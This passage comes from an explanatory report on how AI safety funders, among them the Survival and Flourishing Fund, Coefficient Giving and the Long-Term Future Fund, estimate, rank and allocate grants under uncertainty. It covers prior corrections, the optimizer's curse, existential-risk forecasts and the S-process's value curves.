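| Factor of 3 | 9 | 22 | 370 |

In the last row, a project whose estimate is 2.1 times higher would have only a 56% chance of being better. Sempere's ranges for GovAI fall between the first two rows, so a similar project's estimate would have to be about 5.6 times higher or lower for us to be 75% sure which project was better. About 60% of the variance in the GovAI estimate comes from one input, the improvement in the odds, so refining the others would barely help.

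If two projects cost the same and their estimates are equally uncertain, a funder who has to choose today should take the one with the higher estimate, even if it has only a 56% chance of being the better project. That chance matters more for deciding whether to investigate further before choosing.

The rule is also optimistic. It assumes the errors within a project are independent, but someone who is too hopeful about one step is probably too hopeful about the others. The adviser's intervals also describe uncertainty about the number a person would settle on after long thought, which is narrower than uncertainty about the truth. The adviser believes most people guess inputs so badly that their rankings mainly reflect their errors.

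### Which errors cancel

Suppose a research project's value is estimated from four inputs: the importance of the problem, the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that a developer uses the result, and the benefit of having the result sooner. Two papers on detecting concealment in language models share the first input and probably the third, so these cancel in the ratio of the two estimates. If each input is uncertain by a factor of q and each project has k inputs of its own, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of q^√(2k). When q is 3, the lead needed for 75% confidence in the ranking falls from a factor of 22 with no shared inputs to 9 with two and 4.7 with three.

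A shared input doesn't cancel if a simulation draws it separately for each project. It also cancels only if it multiplies the whole estimate. If one of the teams also trains two new researchers, the value of that training is added to the value of the paper, and the importance of concealment no longer divides out.

Errors cancel much less when a ranking compares research with advocacy. A paper on detecting concealment and a campaign for a licensing law both reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so an error in the estimated size of that risk may cancel. But we can't infer much about the share of the risk a law could remove from the share a detection method could remove. The errors in those two shares may even go in opposite directions. If alignment turns out to be very hard, the paper may achieve less than expected, while a law that slows development may achieve more.

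If two estimates are each uncertain by a factor of Q, and the errors in their logarithms have correlation ρ, the lead needed for 75% confidence is a factor of Q^√(2(1 − ρ)). When Q is 9, the required lead is a factor of 9 if ρ is 0.5, 22 if ρ is zero and 45 if ρ is −0.5.

A commenter on the adviser's proposal said that the calculations are much less convincing for comparing different kinds of work than for comparing similar projects, even though the adviser considers the choice between kinds of work more important. The commenter preferred the approach of the climate team at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. That team looks for uncertainties that several projects share and compares the projects without converting everything into one unit.

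### Correcting for what is typical

The adviser's rule assumes that, before any estimate is made, a true 100-fold difference between projects is at least as plausible as a 2-fold one. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate deserves less weight than a careful one, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

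His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site he cites handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer. By that formula the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky replaced the imaginary reviews with a prior, which is a distribution of how good such projects usually are. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the best guess is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. For two projects with the same prior and equally uncertain estimates, this means

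corrected lead = apparent lead × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

We can measure everything in powers of ten, so that one unit is an order of magnitude. Suppose the true values of projects have a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of them within a factor of 3 of the median. The estimates have an error of 1, and one project looks 100 times as good as another. The apparent lead is 2 units, and the corrected lead is

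2 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

which is a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The chance that the leading project is really better falls from 92% to 74%.

The correction never changes the order of equally uncertain estimates, but it can change the order of estimates whose uncertainty differs. Suppose a careful evaluation with an error of 0.25 puts one project at 10 times the median, and a rough estimate with an error of 1 puts another at 100 times. The correction reduces the first to 6.3 times the median and the second to 2.5 times, so the first project now ranks higher.

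Karnofsky extended the argument to extravagant claims. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this time in ordinary units, and somebody claims a value of X with an error as large as X, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the larger claim ends up with the smaller value.

He didn't propose that funders do these calculations routinely, because he thought they usually can't quantify their prior. The result depends heavily on that prior. In the table, the apparent lead is always 100-fold and the error is always 1.

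| Standard deviation of true values | What it would mean | Corrected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 95% of projects lie within a range of a factor of 5 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | The example above | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | Roughly Moorhouse's scale for the 15 documents | 24 |
| 3.6 | Roughly Leech's scale | 72 |

Moorhouse's and Leech's scales include their own errors, and the documents they judged varied more than most grant applications do. The true spread among applications is therefore probably smaller than the spread on their scales, but nobody has measured it.

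The main objection to this method is that a wrong prior gives low rankings to the projects a funder most wants to find. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a project worth 100 times the median should turn up about once in 30,000. Even if the evaluator estimated such a project's value correctly, the correction would reduce it to 2.5 times the median. One critic pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones, a difference that would have been nearly impossible under a bell-shaped prior. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky on GiveWell's blog, agreed that estimates need adjusting but thought that neither a normal nor a lognormal prior was right for the most extreme cases.

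A small change to the prior can greatly change the corrected estimate. Suppose one project in a hundred is worth 100 times the median and the rest follow the original prior. A rough estimate of 100 then leaves a 5% chance that the project is one of the rare ones. That chance alone is worth 5 times the median, twice the 2.5 that the original correction gave. If four independent estimates average 100, the error halves and the chance rises to 44%. A funder who suspects an outlier can therefore do better by getting more estimates than by accepting or dismissing the first one.

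An evaluator who has lowered a guess because it looked too good to be true has already applied a prior, so shrinking the result again would correct for the same doubt twice.

### Why the winner disappoints

Choosing the project with the highest estimate creates an upward bias even if no single estimate is biased. A project can rank first because it is good or because the evaluator overestimated it, so the top project is more likely than the others to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

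Smith and Winkler's example has three options and an estimation error of 1. If all three options have a true value of 0, the highest estimate still averages 0.85. If their true values differ, the bias shrinks as the gap between them grows. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper, published after a reader noticed an error in their simulation. For a gap of 1, the original paper gave a bias of 0.22, and the corrected figure is 0.54. The last column shows what the bias would be if the unit were an order of magnitude.

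| True gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate of the winner | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 6 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 1.2 |

More options make the bias worse. Among 100 equally good applications with an error of one order of magnitude, the top-ranked one would typically look about 320 times as good as it is. The funder loses nothing by choosing it over the other 99, but might wrongly choose it over a different use of the money or wrongly decide that it meets a fixed funding threshold.

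In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) applied the idea to lists of threats to humanity. In the basic simulation, an evaluator ranked 100 threats, and each estimate had about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 100 of the truth. The evaluator overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. With 10 threats, the factor was about 1,000.

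Another run mixed 50 well-understood threats, with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 speculative ones, with errors of two orders of magnitude. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but the well-understood one was actually 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one. Larger errors could likewise make speculative alignment projects outrank well-studied ones.

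The size of titotal's headline figure depends on the simulation's settings. One commenter objected that the true probabilities covered about two orders of magnitude and the errors about eight, so the settings guaranteed the result. titotal then tried smaller errors and more varied threats, and still got a median overestimate of over 100-fold. Another commenter objected that the model contains almost no dangerous threats and that its evaluator never learns from evidence. The same commenter said that several people had identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked it against other threats. These objections are good reasons to reject the figure of 50,000 but not to dismiss the bias, though they suggest it is smaller for threats that many people have studied independently.

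GiveWell has corrected for part of the problem. According to titotal, it divided its estimate for deworming by about 8 because the evidence relied so heavily on a single trial. Estimates of existential risk are not based on any trials, and titotal found nobody who reduces them for that reason.

Better estimates could be worth a lot of money. Suppose a funder picks one of 30 projects whose true values have the same spread as before, 0.5 orders of magnitude. If the estimates have an error of 1 order of magnitude, the chosen project is worth about 5 times the median on average. If the error is 0.5, it is worth about 8 times the median. The funder could therefore spend about a third of its budget on halving the error and still expect to do at least as well as by putting the whole budget into the project it would have chosen with the original estimates. Averaging four estimates of each project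 would halve the error, provided their errors are independent.

### One wrong input

Ranges account for uncertainty but don't correct mistakes. Hazem, for example, entered a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe in a career calculator instead of Samotsvety's 25%. With the wrong figure, working in AI safety came out as worth the same as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The career's value is proportional to the risk, so the correct figure raises this to about $170 million a year.

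Hazem's other option was to found a company and donate the profits. For someone who expected to donate $1 million a year, AI safety ranks higher with either figure. For someone who expected to donate $20 million a year, the company ranks higher at 0.75% and AI safety ranks higher at 25%. The error doesn't affect the ranking of two AI safety careers, because it multiplies the estimated value of both by the same amount.

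In the comments, Hazem considered adding pandemics and nuclear war to the calculator and suggested acting on a comparison between causes only if one career came out at least 5 times as good. A 33-fold error would easily exceed that threshold.

The wrong number was hard to spot because it fell between two genuine forecasts that Hazem also cited, 0.38% and 3%. It stood for 40 days, until a member of Samotsvety noticed that even the group's most optimistic forecaster had given a higher figure. Hazem had tested how the result changed with other inputs, but such a test can't show that a number is misattributed. Finding that kind of error requires checking inputs against their sources, and the first to check are those that the whole result is proportional to.

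### Forecasters who didn't converge

The two real forecasts came from a 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, with rewards for doing both well. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%.

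The experts' and superforecasters' figures differ by a factor of 8, enough to reverse many comparisons between causes. If an AI project looks 3 times as good as a pandemic project with the experts' figure, it looks only 0.4 times as good with the superforecasters'. Individual answers varied far more. The middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes another survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

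Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. In a follow-up by the same institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why by looking for questions, answerable by 2030, that would do most to change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists topics including bioweapons, renewable energy and progress on AI benchmarks, and puts the tournament's total at 172 questions. Equal accuracy gives a funder no reason to prefer either group's figure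 for extinction, and accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy over the rest of the century.

The extinction forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a separate survey from April and May 2026, in which both groups expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier. The next wave, covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Those answers can't simply replace the 0.38% and 3%, because the outcome is broader than extinction.

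### Testing an estimate without the final outcome

An evaluator can test parts of an estimate of how much a paper reduced existential risk, even though nobody will observe the actual reduction. The easiest test is to ask the same person again after a few weeks. If the two answers are very different, the estimates are noisy. Similar answers are only weak evidence of accuracy, because the person may remember the first answer or make the same mistake twice.

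A second panel gives more information, because it can help to set the size of Karnofsky's correction. If two panels make independent errors, the correlation between their estimates, measured in logarithms, is

prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The correction multiplies the logarithm of an apparent lead by the correlation between two panels' scores. The correlation of 0.575 between the NeurIPS committees would turn a 100-fold lead into a 14-fold one, and the 0.25 for individual reviewers would turn it into a 3-fold one. These figures are only a guide, because the committees scored quality, not counterfactual value. If both panels share a mistake, such as the same wrong forecast of AI risk, the correlation will be too high and the correction too small.

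The TASTE benchmark estimates that researchers would match experienced colleagues' preferences between AI safety proposals 77% of the time. If the pairs were random and the judgments followed bell curves, this would mean a correlation of about 0.75, which would reduce a 100-fold lead to 32-fold. Pairs with an obvious winner would inflate the agreement rate.

A funder could also ask evaluators to predict what a more careful panel will say about a project in two years, then reward the most accurate. The tournament similarly rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts on questions too distant to resolve. This gives forecasters a reason to understand opposing views, but it rewards them for predicting the panel's opinion even when the panel is wrong.

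Evaluators can check their predictions about intermediate results, such as whether a method will still work on next year's models or whether an AI company will adopt it. In the example with four inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 3, learning one input exactly for both projects reduces the lead needed for 75% confidence from 22 to 15, and learning two reduces it to 9. The remaining inputs, such as the chance that concealment would otherwise lead to a catastrophe, may never be observable.

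For those, the best available test may be on a different subject. titotal suggests asking a research group to rank dangers whose true probabilities are known, to see whether it overestimates the top ones as much as the simulation predicts. A funder could do the same with old grants in a field with measurable results, giving the evaluators only the information available at the time of the award.

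## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns value curves into grants

Unlike Sempere's judges, evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund have to spend money according to their answers. The fund recommends grants for wealthy donors to make, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of the money goes to work on AI. According to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, Tallinn developed the method with Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others. The S stands for "simulation", because evaluators use an app that simulates grants from the numbers they enter.

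### From an application to a curve

An application normally needs a Speculation Grant before it can enter a round. Some 30 to 40 people, called speculators, have budgets for making these grants quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has evaluated applications for the fund in four rounds, gives the minimum grant as $10,000 and calls the requirement a strong quality filter (*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, 2024). Speculators get larger budgets if the main evaluators later rate their choices highly, so they have an incentive to predict those evaluators' opinions.

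The fund has between four and twelve main evaluators, called recommenders. Each recommender draws a curve for each organisation, showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the organisation has already received. The curve can stay level or fall, but not rise. Recommenders then read each other's notes, argue in several meetings and revise their curves. In 2024 they met three or four times, for three hours each time.

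Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more money, and these curves determine their budgets. The program then has the recommenders take turns. At each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to the organisation with the highest remaining marginal value on that recommender's curves. The gift moves the organisation further along everyone's curves, and the turns continue until the budgets run out. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process didn't recommend.

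Speculation Grants count towards the total, but organisations keep them even if the final recommendation is lower. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety had received $433,911 in Speculation Grants, more than its final recommendation of $289,000.

### Two recommenders and three organisations

Suppose Ann and Ben each have $100,000 to allocate. The table shows how much each of them values the first dollar given to each organisation. Every curve is a straight line that falls by 2 points for each $100,000 the organisation receives, except Ann's curve for the theory group, which is always zero.

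| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability lab | 10 | 7 |
| Policy group | 9 | 6 |
| Theory group | 0 | 10 |

Ann gives her first $50,000 to the lab, which lowers the lab's marginal value to 9, the same as the policy group's. She then alternates between the two. Ben gives everything to the theory group, because the last dollar he gives it is worth about 8 to him and the lab's first is worth 7.

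If a program averaged the two sets of curves instead, the first dollars would be worth 8.5 at the lab, 7.5 at the policy group and 5 at the theory group. It would spend the whole $200,000 on the lab and the policy group, where the next dollars would still be worth 6 after that spending.

| | Taking turns | Average of the curves | Taking turns, with $150,000 for Ann and $50,000 for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
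| Interpretability lab | $75,000 | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| Policy group | $25,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Theory group | $100,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

The theory group gets a grant because one recommender is enthusiastic about it, even though the only other recommender considers it worthless. The fund intends this, because it wants to support projects that at least one recommender is excited about, whether or not the others agree. Tallinn can shrink the theory group's grant by giving Ben less money, as in the last column.

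Taking turns also gives recommenders a reason to hide their agreement. Suppose Ben really values the lab's first dollar at 12, so that both recommenders like the lab best. If he enters 12, he and Ann share the cost of the lab. The lab gets about $117,000, the policy group $67,000 and the theory group $17,000. If he enters 7, Ann alone pays for the lab and the grants are those in the first column. By Ben's true values, this second outcome is about 6% better than the first, although the lab gets $42,000 less.

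Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, agrees that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. A recommender who tried would risk a smaller budget.

### What the numbers mean

Ben's 10 for the theory group has no unit. If he multiplied all his values by 1,000, he would make the same grants, because the program only selects the highest of his remaining values. The $100,000 grant therefore doesn't show how much risk the theory group will remove, and Ben might think all three organisations are nearly useless. In 2021, recommenders could also rate an imaginary organisation called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round. That let them set a funding bar, but only relative to what they expected a later round to fund.

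Each recommender's scale cancels out, so the program does not have to reconcile estimates from judges like Moorhouse and Leech, who spread the same documents over very different ranges. Scale does matter for the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that spends its own budget according to the average of everyone's curves. The fund has to put the curves on a common scale before averaging them, and it weights them to give each recommender equal influence.

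The ratios between a recommender's values still affect the grants. If the lab's curve starts at 10 and reaches zero at $500,000, the lab gets $50,000 before an organisation starting at 9 gets anything, but $450,000 before one starting at 1. A recommender who thinks the lab is ten times as good as the alternative, but enters 10 and 9 to seem reasonable, will give the alternative too much money. In his first round, in 2021, Mowshowitz thought that honest values should differ by orders of magnitude, but nobody entered values like that.

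Recommenders can also misjudge the shape of a curve. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a first-time recommender named Zach describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague raised some of the limits after Zach disagreed. Another recommender replied that he might be that colleague and that the numbers had made more sense in context.

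A recommender may also give an organisation a low curve without having a low opinion of its work. In 2024, Mowshowitz put little value on large grants to METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, because he thought it could easily raise money elsewhere. He made this adjustment for counterfactual value by judgment. Zach thinks recommenders generally pay too little attention to what other funders would do, partly because the software doesn't draw their attention to it.

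### Where $34 million went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, including a Freedom Track for work on preventing AI from concentrating authority and a Fairness Track for work on using AI to help disempowered people. Recommenders in every track could support any applicant.

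| Track | Recommenders | Expected | Recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic Mean | – | – | $3.58 million | – |

On average, a Freedom recommender directed almost eight times as much money as a Fairness recommender. So an applicant's prospects depended heavily on which evaluators Tallinn trusted, as well as on what those evaluators thought of the application.

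About 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The AI money paid for policy work, journalism and training as well as alignment research.

Of the 88 grants in the announcement, 30 were funded by a single track. AI Safety Camp's $200,000, for example, came entirely from the Freedom Track. Only six grants drew on all three tracks and the Synthetic Mean. The biggest contrast between tracks was in funding for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, which got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track.

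These splits show who paid, but they are an imperfect guide to who disagreed. Once the Freedom recommenders had given MIRI $1.5 million, the other recommenders probably saw less value in giving it another dollar. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was also one of the six Main Track recommenders, and the fund normally excludes people from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest.

Recommenders can publicly disown a grant but can't stop it. At least two disowned a $667,000 recommendation to the company Ovelle Bio. The Synthetic Mean still supplied $108,000 of that sum, so the average opinion of the company was favourable enough for it to compete with other applicants.

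About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if an organisation raises money from others. GovAI, for instance, had a pledge of $696,000 at 25 cents per outside dollar, so it would have to raise about $2.8 million to claim all of it. The program gave applicants who accepted pledges a boost, to reflect what the outside money would achieve. The boost makes sense if the outside donors would otherwise have spent the money on something less useful, but it overstates the grant's value if they would have given to GovAI anyway. Zach expects that several recommenders in 2026 left the pledge settings at their defaults, and doubts that most of them understood how pledges worked.

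The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026. Of that, $14 million to $28 million would go through its three existing tracks, and the rest through new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

### Six minutes per application

The 2026 round had about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. The fund told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. If meetings took 9 to 12 of those hours, as in 2024, that left about 20 hours for the applications, or six minutes each. Sempere's volunteers spent at least twice as long on each of their nine grants.

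Recommenders had to form an opinion on only 50 of the applications, which would allow 24 minutes for each if they ignored the rest. But they also had to skim the others. Zach had one hour to rate all 200 from 0 to 4 by how much they interested him, or about 20 seconds each, and found it impossible. He thinks he didn't read any application in full, because they were so long, and he reports that recommenders often relied on AI summaries. He spent far more than 30 hours on the round, and Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times that.

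A staff member at Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, replied that recommenders did divide the applications among themselves for closer investigation. The staff member also defended the long application form, saying that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications and leave less time for the others.

Mowshowitz compared the 2024 round to "blitz chess". He read most applications once, looked at a few of the linked documents and moved on if nothing stood out. Even the applicants he investigated most closely usually got only 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project, or when he could verify an impressive result. He admitted that this favours insiders and tried to correct for it, but doubted that he had done enough.

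Recommenders who trust the same people will make the same mistakes. Twelve favourable curves might then reflect one person's good opinion of an applicant, and the meetings can spread that opinion further. The 2024 round separated the tracks, so Mowshowitz could compare notes with only two other recommenders. This kept the tracks' opinions more independent but made the work harder to divide.

The accuracy of value curves matters more now than it did when Mowshowitz started. In 2021 he had enough money for every applicant he thought worth funding, so he mainly had to decide whether each one was good enough. By 2025, he writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), there were more good applicants than the fund could support, so an error in a curve can take a grant away from a better project.

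### What applicants learn to ask for

Until the fund changed the curves, an applicant could get a larger grant by asking for more. A recommender could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money became useless, and how much the curve bent between those two points. Suppose a curve starts at 10 and the recommender's money runs out when marginal values have fallen to 8.5. If the curve is a straight line that reaches zero at $100,000, the organisation gets $15,000. If the organisation persuades the recommender that it could use $500,000, the line reaches zero there instead, and the organisation gets $75,000.

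Mowshowitz pointed out after the 2021 round that the process rewarded large requests and tidy stories with credible names attached. In 2024 he received many such applications, some from organisations asking for far more than they had ever spent. In response, he made a separate pass through the applications to reward modest requests and mark down aggressive ones.

By then, recommenders could also build a curve from several straight pieces. For example, they could keep the value at 10 up to $100,000 and drop it to zero after that, so an organisation with a good use for exactly $100,000 could get that amount. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for more still helped slightly on average, although it had clearly backfired with at least one recommender.

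### Whether one enthusiast should be enough

The S-process suits a field where evaluators disagree about which research matters, because it funds the favourites of several schools of thought. A committee that averaged its members' opinions would tend to fund work that none of them objected to. Mowshowitz thinks many of the best opportunities have a small chance of an enormous payoff, and gives abstract mathematics as an example of work that evaluators find hard to back. Under the S-process, one convinced recommender can be enough to get such work funded.

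The drawback is a version of the optimizer's curse. Suppose twelve recommenders judge the same organisation, and their estimates are typically off by about a factor of ten, with independent errors. The highest estimate will typically be about 40 times too high, and the recommender who made it is the most likely to fund the organisation. The curse is weaker in practice, because a recommender funds an organisation only if it beats their other favourites, which they have probably overestimated too. Colleagues can also talk an enthusiast out of a mistake. But the program distinguishes a colleague who thinks a project is harmful from one who thinks it is merely useless only through the Synthetic Mean.

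*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026) compares the method with an ordinary foundation, whose permanent staff can follow an organisation for years, negotiate conditions and keep sensitive grants private. Foundation staff can also decide that a project should exist and look for people to start it, but a recommender who serves for a few months can't promise those people any money. The fund has some continuity because three to six recommenders usually return from earlier rounds, and the speculators and paid staff stay on.

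Habryka's main defence of the process is that recommenders criticise each other in front of the donor, whereas people who work at a foundation share a reputation and so have a reason to hide their disagreements and protect one another. The counterargument is that recommenders who compete for a donor's money will tell him what he wants to hear. Both could be true, but a donor who reads the recommenders' arguments with each other is at least better placed to notice flattery.

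The curves also show where the next dollar should go after the budget runs out. The fund used them this way in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which recommends that other donors make grants beyond what Tallinn provided.

Despite his complaints, Zach guessed that the grants achieve over half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. He blamed the software and organisation more than the basic idea. Mowshowitz considered Zach's specific criticisms valid but remained positive about the fund overall.

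In 2026 Habryka launched a separate platform meant to fix some of these problems. Donors and evaluators state the order in which they would spend their money, and people who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). If one has $3 million, another has $1 million and both want a project to get $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, and they earn 2% of the money they direct. Habryka expected about $20 million in the first round, so their fees could total $400,000, which would pay for a lot more than six minutes per application. The fee also gives evaluators a financial reason to recommend whatever donors already like.

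## What other funders do with the numbers

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the numbers that evaluators enter largely determine who gets money. Most of the money for AI safety comes from funders who work differently. Coefficient Giving, the largest by far, gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. (80,000 Hours gives career advice. Coefficient is its main funder, and the guide's author used to work there.)

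| Funder | Does it estimate the value of AI safety grants? | Who can see the estimates? | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Sometimes, roughly | Staff | A grantmaker's judgement and usually one other approval |
| Long-Term Future Fund (in 2023) | For perhaps 5–20% of grants | Mostly its managers | An average score |
| Longview Philanthropy | It says so | Probably its donors | Unknown |
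| Manifund | It has published one analysis, of videos | Everyone | Individual donors |
| Cross-Cause Fund | For whole funds, not single grants | Everyone | Allocations from a model |

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient publishes worked estimates for global health. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, its global health staff explained that they compare each grant with giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. To meet their funding bar, a grant must do slightly over 2,000 times as much good.

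One of their grants paid for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. The staff estimated that widespread use would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year, which they valued at $54 billion, and that the trial would bring this about one year sooner. They put the chance of success at 40% and the cost of all the remaining research and rollout at $7 million:

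0.4 × $54 billion / $7 million ≈ 3,000

The grant therefore cleared the bar. More than a year later, the staff revisited the calculation and decided that they should have assumed a 30% chance of success and a speed-up of three years. Those two changes multiply the estimate by 2.25. The staff would also have allowed more time for doctors to adopt the drug, which lowers the estimate. Even in global health, the staff treat such a calculation as one of several considerations, along with the applicant's leadership and track record.

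Coefficient doesn't use the 2,000x bar for AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They may still calculate part of a problem, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress.

The best-documented use of numbers in Coefficient's AI grants followed a shortage of money. In November 2022, after a fall in the value of its main donors' shares, it paused most new grants for work on the long-run future, including AI. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, describes how the staff set a new bar:

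1. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months, using rough estimates of impact and their own intuitions, and Karnofsky merged the rankings. The first $1 million of a grant could rank well above the next $1 million.
2. The staff worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years.
3. They divided the ranking into tiers and added up what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.
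4. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant would take little time to investigate.

If investments earn 5% a year, a funder with $1 billion can spend about $80 million a year for 20 years or $55 million a year for 50. At the rate Coefficient chose, about 40% of the money it granted over the 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better.

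Numbers changed what Coefficient would fund, and the decisive one was the size of the budget. The ranking doesn't show how much good a tier-4 grant does. Grantmakers ask whether a new application is at least as good value as the weakest tier-4 grants they know.

The instructions for the ranking were also ambiguous. Rankers were supposed to put one grant above another if Coefficient would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Suppose a $10 million grant does 100 units of good and a $100,000 grant does 5. Under this rule the large grant ranks higher, although the small one does five times as much good per dollar. Karnofsky later concluded that value per dollar was the better rule, and suspected that most of the rankers had used it anyway.

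Karnofsky agreed that estimating every grant's value per dollar would be better in theory. He had tried it and seen others try, but the results had never convinced him enough to override his informal judgment. He thought doing it well would take much more time, and he preferred to spend that time finding and evaluating grants.

By 2026, staff time was scarcer than money. Luke Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it has shortened its investigations and that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It also reports its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Outsiders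 have complained of slowness, and according to *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, evaluations at Coefficient usually take months. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient in 2026, has the impression that AI safety funders in general investigate less rigorously than they did a year earlier.

Scott Alexander asked Muehlhauser why groups such as METR and MATS could each use another $10 million if Coefficient had more money than it could give away. Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but one of his general explanations was that a group may have good uses for more money that still fall below Coefficient's "ROI bar", its minimum return on investment. He didn't say what the bar was or what unit it was in, so it may still be a comparison with other grants.

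Coefficient collects data on some of its AI work. In 2023, the team that funds training and recruitment surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four greatest influences on their careers, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. This is evidence that the programmes matter to the people who enter the field, but it doesn't show how many of them would have entered anyway, or how many others took part in the programmes and then left. A member of the team argues that such programmes are undervalued, but admits to having no rigorous way to compare them with direct research.

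### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund decides grants using scores that aren't estimates of the grants' value. According to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold.

Suppose three managers give an application 5, 5 and −2, for an average of 2.7. The fund would have accepted it in July 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, and rejected it in August, when it was 2.9. If one manager loved an application and two considered it mediocre, scoring it 5, 1 and 1, the average would be 2.3 and the fund would have rejected it in both months. Under the S-process, the manager who loved it could have funded it alone.

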